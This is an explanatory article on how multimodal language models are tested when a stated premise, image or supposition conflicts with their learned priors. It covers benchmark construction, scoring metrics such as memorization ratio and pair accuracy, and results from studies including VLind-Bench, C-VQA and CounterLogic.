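# When Stated Premises Conflict with World Knowledge: How Multimodal Models Are Tested and What They Do

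## What it means for a premise to conflict with what a model knows

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images or video as input. People use these models to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about both. Each answer draws on the prompt and on what the model learned in training. The two usually agree, but researchers are increasingly studying what models do when the two conflict.

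A test item might state "Sunflowers are purple", or show a photograph of a sunflower recoloured so that its petals are purple, and then ask what colour the sunflower is. The sentence or photograph is the *premise*, meaning the statement, image or rule on which the answer should be based. It supports "purple", the *context answer*, where *context* means everything in the prompt. The model was trained on many examples of yellow sunflowers, so it also has a *learned prior*, an expectation that exists before it processes the prompt. This prior favours "yellow", the *prior answer*. The item is *prior-conflicting* because the two answers differ. A matching item with an ordinary yellow sunflower is *prior-consistent*.

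Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, use nearly the same terms and explain why ordinary items reveal so little about how a model reached its answer. A model can find the number of legs on a peacock by recognising the bird and recalling that peacocks have two, or by locating the legs in the picture and counting them. Both methods give 2 for a normal peacock. Only a counterfactual image, one that shows something normally false, can reveal which method the model used. When the peacock has three legs, models often still answer 2.

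A premise conflicts with what a particular model expects, which may or may not be true. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, therefore asked each model each question five times with no supporting passage and kept the question only if all five answers agreed. This filter, along with some cleaning of the passages, reduced a pool of 9,544 questions to 2,695 for GPT-5.4 and 1,198 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a model's consistent answer was false, they paired it with the true passage, so some of the conflicting premises in their data are true.

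### How a picture reaches the language model

Most multimodal models join three parts, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Seeing or Knowing?*. A vision encoder divides the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A projector, usually a small network, converts those lists into the format that the language model uses for words; the results are visual tokens. The language model then takes the visual tokens and the words of the prompt as one sequence and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word):

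p(next token | image, text so far) = softmax(W h)

Here h is the last layer's output vector at the current position, W is a matrix that turns h into one score per token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The formula has no separate term for the learned prior, which is stored in the weights and so affects every step that produces h. The formula also has no term for how much to trust the image.

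The language model learned from far more text than the captioned images later used to connect it to the encoder. Li and colleagues suspect that this imbalance is why a model may answer from prior knowledge instead of from the picture. But the imbalance can't explain every error, because models also sometimes follow the picture when told to ignore it. In their example, a model told to consider only the image answered "4" for the number of legs on a doctored horse. When told to ignore the image, it answered "red" for the rind of a recoloured watermelon, although an overpowering prior would have produced "green". They therefore score a model on both instructions together, a measure known as pair accuracy.

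The same premise can be stated in words or shown in a picture. One test set pairs each counterfactual image with a one-sentence statement of the same content, such as "The Eiffel Tower stands in a desert." In either form, the answer based on the context is "desert" and the answer based on prior knowledge is "cityscape".

### Three standings a premise can have

Whether "purple" is the right answer depends on why the premise is in the prompt. The premise may be an assumption to reason from, evidence that may be newer than the model's training, or a claim that may be false.

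A supposition requires a model to set aside one belief while keeping the rest of its knowledge in force, and part of the difficulty is judging how much to set aside. For example, a model might be asked what colour a field of sunflowers would look from the air if sunflowers were purple. The answer is purple, and a reply that sunflowers are really yellow would be true but would not answer the question. The purple flowers would still need light and water. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) collects 220 open-ended questions of this kind, each with an explicit counterfactual premise. Its scientific and technical questions test whether a model can follow the consequences of the premise without breaking the other constraints of the subject.

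A model should treat evidence that may be newer than its training as a report rather than a supposition. For example, a passage dated last month may name a new chief executive, while a model whose training ended a year ago would name the predecessor. The model should give the new name unless it has some reason to doubt the passage. In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar study facts that have changed since a model's training cutoff and ask whether mutability, meaning how readily a fact changes, can help resolve the conflict. The idea is attractive because a passage that names a new chief executive reports a common kind of change, while one that revises the boiling point of water deserves much less credit, however recent its date.

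Some passages are simply wrong. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) includes a passage about toothache that warns against ordinary painkillers and recommends sandpaper and a few drops of motor oil. A model should answer from its own knowledge when someone in pain asks for advice, but it should report the sandpaper and motor oil when asked only what the passage recommends. Automatic graders can also miss this distinction. GPT-4o, used to check answers against the passage, marked a faithful answer wrong because the advice in it was harmful.

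The same researchers measured how much the task matters by giving models the same contradiction in different tasks. They tested five small open models and the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2. When the task was to answer from the passage alone, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on passages that implausibly contradicted its prior than on passages that agreed with it. When the task was to answer from memory and ignore the passage, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. So the same model relied too much on memory in the first task and too much on the prompt in the second. Making it follow the prompt more would help in the first and hurt in the second. Sun and colleagues saw this trade-off when they added explanations to the contradicting passages, which raised accuracy on passage-only questions and lowered it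 on memory-only ones.

When the premise is a picture, a single word in the question can determine whether a model should answer from the picture or from what it knows. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) provides photographs of everyday objects in the wrong colour, made by shifting the hue and leaving texture and shading alone. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) pairs these photographs with two questions. Shown a blue strawberry, a model should answer "blue" when asked what colour the strawberry is "here", and "red" when asked what colour a strawberry is "usually", even though the blue one is still in view.

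Earlier classifications sort conflicts by cause and cover only some of these cases. *ConflictBank* (2024) separates misinformation from outdated knowledge and adds a type for words with several meanings, which is arguably less a conflict than a misunderstanding. It reasonably leaves out suppositions, since they assert nothing. In ordinary use, people rarely say how a premise should be taken. Someone who pastes a document into a prompt, for example, seldom says whether to believe it, and without that information there may be no fact about which answer is correct.

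### Contradicting the scene and contradicting a fact

Premises also differ in what they contradict. If a caption says the sunflower in a photograph is purple but the photograph shows a yellow one, the premise contradicts the image. If the photograph shows a purple sunflower, or the text says that sunflowers in general are purple, the premise contradicts an established fact.

*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the facts a model can draw on into those the image supports, those the text states and those stored in the model's weights. A conflict is a pair of statements, from two different sources, that cannot both be true. A conflict between the image and the text is a scene conflict, and a conflict between either of them and the stored facts is a fact conflict.

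Scene conflicts and fact conflicts differ in where the opposing evidence lies. In a scene conflict, the prompt contains everything needed to catch the error, so the model needs no prior knowledge of the subject. For example, a caption may call a mug green when the photograph shows a blue one, even though nothing in training favours either colour. In a fact conflict, the opposing evidence exists only in the model's weights. If a photograph of a sunflower has been edited to make the petals purple, examining it more closely will only confirm that they are purple, and the model must already know what colour sunflowers usually are to catch the error.

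A carelessly designed test item can contradict both the image and the model's prior knowledge. If a caption calls a yellow sunflower purple, a model that answers "yellow" may have used the image or remembered the usual color of sunflowers. Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by building each example around exactly one pair of conflicting sources.

In the text-only literature, a fact conflict is a *context-memory conflict*, and a contradiction between two parts of the prompt is an *inter-context conflict*. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists both, along with *intra-memory conflict*, where a model answers differently when someone rephrases the question. A model in that last situation has no stable prior for a premise to conflict with.

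A contradiction in the prompt does not always enter the model's reasoning. Tang and colleagues had three open models of 7 to 11 billion parameters reason at length about contradictory inputs, then used another language model to mark passages that relied on incompatible facts. Such passages appeared in 78% to 90% of samples overall, and in 60%, 64% and 89% of samples where the image conflicted with the model's memory. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the marking was automatic and the models are small, but a fair number of contradictions evidently had no visible effect on the reasoning.

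### Origins in text-only models

Researchers developed these ideas on text before applying them to images. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) gave the problem its standard form. The researchers took questions whose answer was a name, date or number, found the passage that contained the answer, and replaced every mention of it with something else. In one example, the altered passage about the First World War said that the United States declared war on Taiwan, and the model had to answer whom the United States fought. The context answer is Taiwan, but the model answered Germany.

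They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and computed a *memorization ratio*:

M = p(original) / (p(original) + p(substitute))

The ratio is the share of questions on which the model kept the original answer after the swap, divided by the share on which it gave either the original or the substitute. A ratio of 0 means that whenever the model gave one of these two answers, it followed the passage. The main model tested was T5, a text model fine-tuned to answer questions. Larger versions relied on memory more. As size grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% on questions where the question or its answer had appeared in the fine-tuning data.

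Adding passages with swapped answers to the training data weakened this habit, cutting the ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. Models trained on passages that were less relevant relied more on memory, which suggests that they had learned how much to trust passages in general. Longpre and colleagues also tried absurd swaps, and conceded that a model might have good reason to doubt the text in these cases. When they replaced a number or date with a word of another type, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. Most people would consider this sensible, but their main measure counts it as a failure to read the passage.

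Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, put the contradiction into demonstrations, the worked examples in a prompt. They showed models film reviews and other short texts with the labels reversed, so that every positive review was labeled "negative", then asked them to label a new text. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that learned the reversal should score well below 50%, the level of guessing. With 16 demonstrations per label, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, where a perfect reversal would have given 9.7%. The GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, which suggests that larger models followed the prompt more.

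Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, weakened the effect. Google's PaLM went as low as 31%, while its instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) restored much of the ability to follow reversed labels by training models on examples with arbitrary symbols for labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models matched the reversed labels for only about half the film reviews in two datasets. That paper also reports an "override rate" of exactly zero, but the rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed label, which is impossible when there are only two choices.

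The two findings about size are probably compatible, since a larger model may well be better both at remembering facts and at learning rules. Longpre and colleagues tested models on facts that fine-tuning had often reinforced, and the swapped passage made a false claim about history. Wei and colleagues changed a convention without changing the weights. They consistently reversed "positive" and "negative", which is closer to introducing a new rule than to making a false claim.

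These early models are long out of date, but researchers still use the swapped passages. In 2026, Lee and colleagues gave the passages to 13 multimodal models, once as text and once as a picture of the same text, and counted how often each model gave the passage's answer in all three tries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so about 20 percentage points more often when the passage was a picture, and GPT-5.4 did so 2.5 points more often. The older GPT-4o did so 7.6 points less often.

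## How a conflict test is built and scored

A vision-language model that answers "2" when shown a three-legged peacock and asked how many legs it has may be relying on what it learned about birds. It may also have miscounted, missed the third leg or guessed, and the answer would be the same. Most of the work in building a conflict test is ruling out these other explanations before scoring.

### Building a test item

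Test designers first check that the model can recall the relevant fact when nothing contradicts it. A model that doesn't know who designed a building will probably accept whatever architect a passage names, and without this check the test would count that as giving up a belief. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, collected 37,970 false statements about people, buildings and artworks. For each of seven open models, they kept only the cases in which the model could identify the subject and recall the true fact without seeing the false statement. More than 1,000 cases per model remained. Lee, Yoon and Kim filter for the same purpose by requiring five matching answers. They point out that earlier work on multimodal conflicts skipped this check or assumed that a model's memory is always correct.

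Tests that use images have often used one list of common-sense answers for all models. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, compared the priors of six models and found that agreement between models fell below 80%. A fixed list will therefore give the wrong prior answer for some models on some items. Ma and colleagues instead ask each model every question without the image and treat its reply as its prior answer.

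The model must also be able to perceive the altered property, or errors caused by poor vision may be attributed to a learned prior. *Pixels Versus Priors* checks this directly by pairing each recoloured photograph with a question about "this" object and a question about "most" objects of its kind. Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model from 2024, named the colour of "this" object correctly for 83.7% of the recoloured photographs and 85.2% of the originals, so it perceived the odd colours nearly as well as the normal ones. When the question was about "most" such objects, its accuracy fell from 87.1% with the originals to 47.5% with the recoloured versions, and neither poor vision nor missing knowledge of the usual colours can explain much of that drop.

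*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* applies the check item by item. It keeps a recoloured photograph only if the model answers correctly about both the pictured colour and the usual one. This suits a study of how a network resolves a conflict, but the remaining items can't show how often models fail, because the filter has removed the items the model got wrong.

Next, the designers change the property in question and leave everything else alone. A change in background, pose or sharpness could cause an error that looks like the effect of a prior. *Pixels Versus Priors* shifts only the hue. The designers choose the new colour from the five common colours that a model rates least likely for that object, and they avoid easily confused pairs such as red and orange. For questions about size, they rescale two objects and stand them on the same dashed line so that a shrunken object does not look far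 away.

The same precaution matters for text. Lee, Yoon and Kim gave models a written passage followed by a picture of another passage that supported a different answer. They scored each model's preference from −100 (only the text) to 100 (only the picture). OmniVinci, an open model, scored 87 when another language model had written whole new passages for the test, and −1 when the passages differed only in the swapped answer. They suspect the gap comes from how much the passages differed. If so, a test built from wholly rewritten passages partly measures the effect of the rewriting.

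Each prior-conflicting item also needs a prior-consistent twin. Image generators leave traces, and a model might do worse on generated images for that reason alone. Wang and colleagues therefore had Google's Gemini make or remake the ordinary images as well as the altered ones. In their set, an octagonal stop sign and its diamond-shaped twin come from the same generator, with the same lettering and colours. The effect of the conflict is then the difference between two accuracies:

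conflict gap = accuracy on prior-consistent items − accuracy on prior-conflicting items

People still have to check the generated images. Two annotators labelled each of Wang and colleagues' images without knowing the intended answer, and an image was kept only if both chose that answer and found no visible flaw. Of 936 altered images, 510 passed. The pass rate was about 90% for colours and shapes but only 36% for leg counts, perhaps because image generators are also biased towards the usual number of legs. Because the remaining images are the ones a generator could draw clearly, they may be easier than a random sample of odd animals.

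Balancing the answers helps prevent a model from seeming to count well by always replying "4" when most animals in a test have four legs. Wang and colleagues capped the number of images for each answer, but balancing everything at once is hard. In their task on the direction an object faces, all the ordinary images show objects facing front, back, left or right, and all the altered ones show objects facing up or down. Qwen3-VL 32B scored 93.3% on the ordinary images and 45.9% on the altered ones. The researchers acknowledge that this gap could reflect what the model expects of particular objects or a general difficulty with "up" and "down".

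Finally, the designers confirm that nobody can solve the item without the premise. Ma and colleagues found that models could correctly answer over 15% of the items in existing image tests without the image. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses by weak models. Others came from the wording of the question. For example, "what is unusual in this image?" implies that something is odd, and "what color is the watermelon?" does not specify the flesh or the rind. In other cases, the model's prior already matched the supposedly surprising answer, so the item contained no conflict for that model. A correct answer in any of these cases does not show that the model used the image.

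Ma and colleagues detect all three problems by running the models without images, and they drop the affected items separately for each model. This removed 22 of the 4,500 items for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 381 for the smallest model tested, which has half a billion parameters.

### VLind-Bench: checks in stages

*VLind-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) arranges several of these checks in a sequence that a model must pass before its final answer counts. At each stage, the model receives an image and judges two statements, one true and one false. One item uses a generated picture of the Statue of Liberty holding a sword.

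| Stage | What the model receives | True statement | False statement | Explanation tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense knowledge | Picture of the ordinary statue | The statue is holding a torch | The statue is holding a sword | The model lacks the fact |
| Visual perception | Picture with the sword | There is the Statue of Liberty | There is an umbrella | The model cannot recognise the object |
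| Commonsense bias | Picture with the sword, and a sentence describing it | The statue is holding a sword | The statue is holding a torch | The model will not affirm anything that contradicts common sense |
| Language prior | Picture with the sword, no sentence | The statue is holding a sword | The statue is holding a torch | The model answers from memory instead of the picture |

A model passes a stage only if it judges both statements correctly. A model that always replies "True" therefore scores zero, and one that guesses at random passes a quarter of the time. The score for a stage is

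S = items passed at this stage / items that passed the earlier stages it depends on

The knowledge and perception stages cover every item. The bias stage covers only items that passed the knowledge stage, and the final stage covers only items that passed all three earlier stages. The models below date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are more useful for illustrating the method than for describing current systems.

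| Model | Knowledge | Perception | Bias | Language prior | Language prior, without staging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0% | 96.0% | 96.8% | 89.8% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4V | 90.1% | 85.4% | 90.8% | 77.6% | 75.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 72B | 94.4% | 95.7% | 76.1% | 58.6% | 46.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 59.9% | 92.1% | 40.9% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 58.6% | 73.5% | 28.2% | 14.6% | 21.0% |

Staging reveals a difference between the last two models, which both score about 21% without it, slightly worse than guessing. With staging, LLaVA-1.5 passes 42.0% of the items that reach the final stage and InstructBLIP passes 14.6%. InstructBLIP's scores imply that at most 17% of items reached the final stage (0.586 × 0.282) and that it passed at most 2.4% of all items there. So nearly nine in ten of its unstaged successes came on items where it had already failed a more basic check, and most of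 those successes were probably luck.

The drawback is that each model's final score covers a different set of items. Up to 90% of items reached the final stage for GPT-4o, but no more than a quarter did for LLaVA-1.5, and those were presumably the easiest for that model.

The perception stage also tests only whether the model recognises the statue, not whether it can see the sword. This gap matters most for the items about weight, such as a gummy bear that outweighs a filing cabinet on a seesaw. OmniLMM 12B, an open model that scored 81.4% on the final stage overall, scored zero on these items. It may have relied on prior knowledge instead of the picture, or it may have been unable to tell which end of the seesaw was down. The perception stage cannot show which, because it tests only whether the model recognises objects such as the gummy bear.

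The knowledge stage has a similar gap. Its picture shows the torch, so some of the original passes may have come from information in the picture rather than from what the model already knew. When the researchers replaced the picture with a blank white one, GPT-4o's score fell from 93.0% to 85.1%. They attribute such drops to the missing information, and add that a blank image is itself an unusual input.

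GPT-4o may also have had a slight advantage, because the researchers used it to find faulty items in the first two stages and checked by hand only the items it failed. Faults that affected other models but not GPT-4o would have stayed in the test.

### Scoring one answer at a time

The simplest score is the rate of prior answers, the share of prior-conflicting items on which the model gives the prior answer:

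R = (number of prior answers) / (number of prior-conflicting items)

Paraselli and colleagues report this rate. Ma and colleagues use a version called the prior adherence rate, which measures how often a model keeps the answer it gave without the image, among items where that answer was wrong.

A model with a low rate may have given some third answer instead of following the premise, so Ma and colleagues also report accuracy on the same items. GPT-5.5 kept its prior answer on 26.0% of them, gave the correct answer on 69.9%, and gave some other answer on about 4%. For InternVL3-14B, an open model, the figure for other answers was about 10%. The memorization ratio from the earlier text-only work excludes these other answers from its denominator, so it can differ from R even for the same set of answers.

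*VTK-Bench* (2026) separates the sources further by linking each answer option to the image, the accompanying text or the learned prior, and reports the share of choices for each. This avoids the ambiguity in the example of the yellow sunflower with the false caption.

These rates treat a model that barely prefers the prior answer like one that is almost certain of it. A log-probability margin records the difference:

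M = log P(prior answer) − log P(context answer)

A positive margin means that the prior answer is more likely, and a negative one means that the context answer is. With natural logarithms, a margin of 0.69 means that the prior answer is twice as likely, and −2.3 means that the context answer is about ten times as likely. Paraselli and colleagues use the margin to measure the effect of disabling parts of a network, since an intervention can change the margin greatly without changing the final answer. Because the margin compares only two answers, it could also change when an unrelated reply becomes likely and both answers become improbable. The researchers checked for this and found little of it.

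Long answers create another difficulty. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so "New York City" tends to lose to "Paris" simply because it has more of them. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) corrects for length by averaging over the L tokens of an answer:

score(answer) = (1/L) × Σ log P(token i | prompt, earlier tokens of the answer)

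The correction can favour an answer like "New York" too much, because "York" is nearly certain after "New" and raises the average. The same paper compares two fixed answers under four prompts: the question alone, with the text, with the image, and with both. The question alone shows the model's initial preference, and the other prompts show how much the text and image change it.

Ma and colleagues measure movement too. If p is the probability of the correct answer with the image and q is its probability without the image, their visual information gain is

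gain = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

A rise from 1% to 90% gives a gain of 6.8. A rise from 0.01% to 30% gives a larger gain, 8.4, even though the model would probably still answer wrongly. A large gain therefore shows that the image strongly affected the model, but not necessarily enough to overcome the prior. Calculating the margin or the gain requires token probabilities, which Ma and colleagues could use only for open models.

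### Pair accuracy

A model that always follows the picture does perfectly when told to use it, and a model that never does so does perfectly when told to ignore it. Pair accuracy gives no credit to either, because an item counts only if the model gets it right under both instructions:

pair accuracy = (1/N) × Σ cᵢ × pᵢ

Here N is the number of items, cᵢ is 1 if the model gives the context answer to item i when told to use the context, and pᵢ is 1 if it gives the prior answer when told to ignore the context. Otherwise, cᵢ and pᵢ are 0.

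Li and colleagues decide whether an answer is right in two ways. Under exact match, the model's written answer must be identical to the expected one. Under probability scoring, the model only has to rank the two candidate answers correctly:

cᵢ = 1 if P(context answer) > P(prior answer) under "use the context"

pᵢ = 1 if P(prior answer) > P(context answer) under "ignore the context"

Pair accuracy is closely tied to the two separate accuracies. Let C be the accuracy under "use the context", P the accuracy under "ignore it", and F the share of items on which the model fails both. Let A be the share on which it passes both, which is the pair accuracy. Adding C and P counts the items in A twice and the items with exactly one pass once. The items with exactly one pass make up 1 − A − F of the total, so

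C + P = 2A + (1 − A − F) = A + 1 − F

and therefore

A = C + P − 1 + F

Under probability scoring, a model whose preference between the two answers never changes with the instruction passes exactly one of the two halves of every item, so C + P = 1, F = 0 and its pair accuracy is zero. This holds whether the model always follows the picture, always follows its prior, or does some of each. Averaging C and P would give it 50%, even though it ignores its instructions.

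The formula can be checked against Li and colleagues' published averages for six small open models under probability scoring. The averages come from WhatIfVis, the team's set of counterfactual images and matching sentences. The formula involves only sums, so it holds for averages as well as for single models.

| | Premise as image | Premise as sentence |
|---|---|---|
| C, told to use the context | 45.7% | 73.9% |
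| P, told to ignore it | 68.9% | 69.5% |
| C + P − 100% | 14.6% | 43.4% |
| Reported pair accuracy | 14.7% | 43.4% |
| Context answer both times | 31.0% | 30.5% |
| Prior answer both times | 54.2% | 26.1% |

The reported figures exceed C + P − 100% by at most 0.1 points, so F is close to zero. Under probability scoring, failing both halves of an item means doing the opposite of each instruction, and these models almost never did that. The instruction almost always either worked or left their preference unchanged, and with images the preference stayed unchanged on about 85% of items.

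Subtracting the pair accuracy from C and from P gives the last two rows. The models stuck to the context answer about equally often in both formats. They stuck to the prior answer twice as often when the premise was an image, which accounts for nearly all of the difference in pair accuracy.

If passing one half of an item were independent of passing the other, the pair accuracy for images would be about 31% (0.457 × 0.689). The actual figure is less than half that, about as low as the separate accuracies allow. A paper that reported only C and P would make these models seem far easier to control than they are.

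F is not always negligible. In another experiment, Li and colleagues dropped the instruction and instead adjusted the models' internal values to favour one source or the other. With images, C was 54.7%, P was 77.6% and pair accuracy was 37.7%, so F was 5.4%. The adjustment therefore produced the wrong answer in both directions on about one item in twenty.

### What can still distort a score

Exact match scores wording as well as content, so it marks "emerald" wrong when the expected answer is "green". For the same six models and images, Li and colleagues report a pair accuracy of 8.2% by exact match and 14.7% by probability. After fine-tuning on the task, the figures were 35.9% and 52.7%. The conditions rank in the same order under both methods, but figures from different papers are hardly comparable unless the papers used the same method. Probability scoring can be too lenient, because it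 can credit a model for preferring "green" to "red" when the model would actually have written something else.

Looser text matching also has problems. Lee, Yoon and Kim accept a reply if it contains the expected answer, so "The passage says Taiwan, but it was Germany" would count as following the passage. They offset this leniency with a strict requirement that all three of a model's replies match. A model that follows the passage 80% of the time, independently on each try, would score only 51%.

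The required answer format also affects the result. Lee, Kim and colleagues normally required a one-word reply of "True" or "False". When they asked for step-by-step reasoning instead, LLaVA-NeXT 72B's score on the final stage of VLind-Bench rose from 58.6% to 72.8%, while OmniLMM 12B's fell from 81.4% to 50.8%. They noticed that the smaller models often gave the answer before the reasoning.

Generated images can distort scores even when they contain no visible flaw. LLaVA-NeXT 72B scored 65.0% on the final stage with photorealistic pictures and 58.2% with cartoons. Lee, Kim and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a cartoon as less realistic and fall back on common sense, which would be fairly reasonable. They also wrote 33 items by hand and illustrated them with different image generators. Most scores changed by only a few points, but one small model's score fell from 68.1% to 50.0%.

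Ma and colleagues object to all impossible pictures because they test both reliance on priors and the ability to reason about the impossible at once. Their images show rare but real situations, such as a boy who has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. Many are photographs from the web, which have no traces of an image generator, but a model may have seen some of them in training.

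Open-ended answers need a judge, usually another language model. *MMCL-Bench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can apply rules taught in the prompt, gives the judge only the response and a list of criteria. The judge never sees the images, so it cannot misread them. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on more than 90% of the criteria when they served as judges. This shows consistency, but judges can share a bias. For example, other judges might well have agreed with the one that rejected a faithful summary of harmful medical advice.

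Chen and colleagues count a task as solved only if the response meets every criterion. The best model they tested, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, solved 26.5% of tasks but met 76.6% of the individual criteria. If a task had five independent criteria and a model met each one 76.6% of the time, it would meet all five 26.4% of the time, close to the observed rate. The strict score therefore depends heavily on how many criteria the designers divide each task into.

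The share of criteria met, by contrast, can overstate how well a model uses the premise, because it can meet some criteria without doing so. Chen and colleagues tested the same model on a subset of the tasks without the material that taught the rule. It solved none of them but still met 41.4% of the criteria.

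## Suppositions stated in words

The word "if" marks a premise as a supposition, which a model should accept even when it is untrue. A question containing "if the TV was off" doesn't claim that the TV is off, so the model has nothing to verify and only has to answer as though it were. Image and video generators have a related task when a prompt describes something unusual or impossible, but they have to depict the supposition rather than answer a question about it.

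### Suppositions about a picture

C-VQA, which Zhang, Zhai and colleagues introduced in *What If the TV Was Off?* (2023), adds suppositions to 3,144 ordinary questions about photographs. In the example behind the title, some of the cats in the photograph appear only on a television screen. A model can find the number of cats by counting them all, but to find how many there would be if the TV was off, it must leave out the ones on the screen. Other suppositions add or remove objects directly, or reverse a yes-or-no answer, as in "Would the cat be asleep if it was woken up?" ChatGPT wrote many of the new questions, and people checked them all against the images.

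The table gives accuracy on the original question, then on the question with the supposition.

| Model | Objects added or removed | Indirect change in number | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 62.0% → 41.0% | 66.4% → 41.2% | 88.0% → 60.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 65.1% → 30.7% | 69.2% → 29.4% | 88.1% → 49.3% |
| BLIP2 | 43.4% → 32.3% | 49.1% → 37.5% | 77.8% → 75.1% |
| ViperGPT | 83.8% → 71.4% | 78.6% → 30.2% | 95.0% → 28.2% |
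| GPT-4V (a tenth of the items) | 50.4% → 14.6% | 56.8% → 40.7% | 65.9% → 48.0% |

The last column is the easiest to interpret because its suppositions usually reverse the right answer. A model that ignored the "if" clause would do well on the original question and badly on the new one. ViperGPT, a system that answers by writing a short program, scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it probably often answered the original question. BLIP2 lost less than three points, so not every model of the time ignored the clause.

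The counting columns are harder to interpret because the new questions are more than twice as long as the old ones and require an extra step of arithmetic or inference, which would make them harder even without a conflict. C-VQA has no matched questions whose supposition is already true of the picture, such as asking how many cats there would be if the TV was on when the picture shows it on, so the drop combines the effects of the conflict and the longer problem. VLind-Bench, by contrast, tests some of the necessary abilities in separate stages.

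These premises also contradict the picture rather than a fact about the world. Televisions are often off, so a model that has never seen the photograph has no reason to expect this one to be on. World knowledge helps the model answer, because it must know that switching off a television removes the cats on its screen. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes a similar question about whether there would be a red sandal in the image if all shoes were removed. The correct answer is no, which a model can work out only if it counts sandals as shoes. A low score on C-VQA is therefore weak evidence that learned priors are hard to override.

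*Eyes Can Deceive* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) presents a larger set called CFMM. It has 1,200 photographs, each with one plain question and four that include a supposition. Every question has two answer options, so guessing would give 50%. One question asks whether a dining table would be to the left or right of a sofa if the two swapped places. Seven open models averaged 78% on the plain questions and 61% on those with a supposition.

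The researchers conclude that models "prefer to believe what they see", and their averages give this some support. Models answered the counterfactual question correctly about 59% of the time when they had answered the plain question correctly, and about 68% of the time when they had got it wrong. A model that repeats its first answer would produce this pattern, because when a supposition reverses the right answer, a wrong answer to the plain question becomes the right answer to the counterfactual one. The difference is modest, though, and repetition can't account for most of the errors.

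CFMM also has one category, out of six, in which the supposition changes how the world works. Accuracy in that category fell by 16 points on average, compared with 26 points for counting. If contradicting world knowledge were the main difficulty, accuracy would probably have fallen more in that category than in counting.

The models tested in both studies are now outdated. Even in early 2025, performance varied widely between models. *MMDT* (2025) reports 19.9% accuracy for LLaVA on counterfactual questions about images, far below GPT-4V and GPT-4o. For videos, *VMDT* (2025) found that suppositions about position were harder than suppositions about number. Once a model has counted the objects, it can easily add two, but swapping one object for another requires it to work out a new spatial relation.

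Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included in *DMC-CF* the control that C-VQA lacks. They used 1,614 short videos of real events and asked whether a given outcome would follow from a supposition. In half of the basic questions, the supposition changes what happened, and the answer is yes. In the other half, it restates something that did happen, so the altered outcome does not follow and the answer is no. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.3% on the first kind and 88.2% on the second. GPT-5.2 scored 59.9% and 90.5%, and the version of Qwen3-VL 235B without extended reasoning scored 42.8% and 92.4%. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL either often disregarded the change or leaned towards answering "no". GPT-5.2 may also have missed some events, because it received still frames taken every two seconds, whereas Gemini received the whole video.

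Adding a second supposition made the task much harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 63.3%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 75.2% to 55.2%, only a little above guessing. The hardest items were those in which the second supposition cancels the outcome of the first, and Gemini got 53.1% of these right. Some of the errors may be in the answer key, since a multimodal model wrote the second suppositions and drew up the causal graphs that determine the answers. The best model of May 2026 evidently had little difficulty with a single supposition about a visible event. The researchers chose to alter events and conditions rather than world knowledge, so these premises also leave the laws of nature unchanged.

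### False premises in a logical argument

Logic provides a clean test of whether a model can reason from a premise that contradicts what it knows, such as "All pigs are birds." An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The argument "All pigs are birds, and all birds have wings, so all pigs have wings" is therefore valid, although its first premise and its conclusion are false.

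*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) introduced CounterLogic, a text-only test of this ability. Its 1,800 arguments use nine logical forms and simple categories, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines. Half of the arguments are valid, and half have conclusions that agree with common knowledge, in all combinations. The researchers tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025 on these arguments and five other datasets, telling them to judge only whether the conclusion followed. On valid arguments, average accuracy was 72% when the conclusion was believable and 58% when it was not.

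People also judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced familiar words with random strings, so that "cat" became something like "nsjf" and world knowledge could not influence the model's answers. Accuracy on these arguments was lower than on the believable ones and higher than on the unbelievable ones. World knowledge therefore raised scores when it agreed with the conclusion and lowered them when it disagreed, so part of the 14-point gap comes from believable arguments that the model got right with help from world knowledge.

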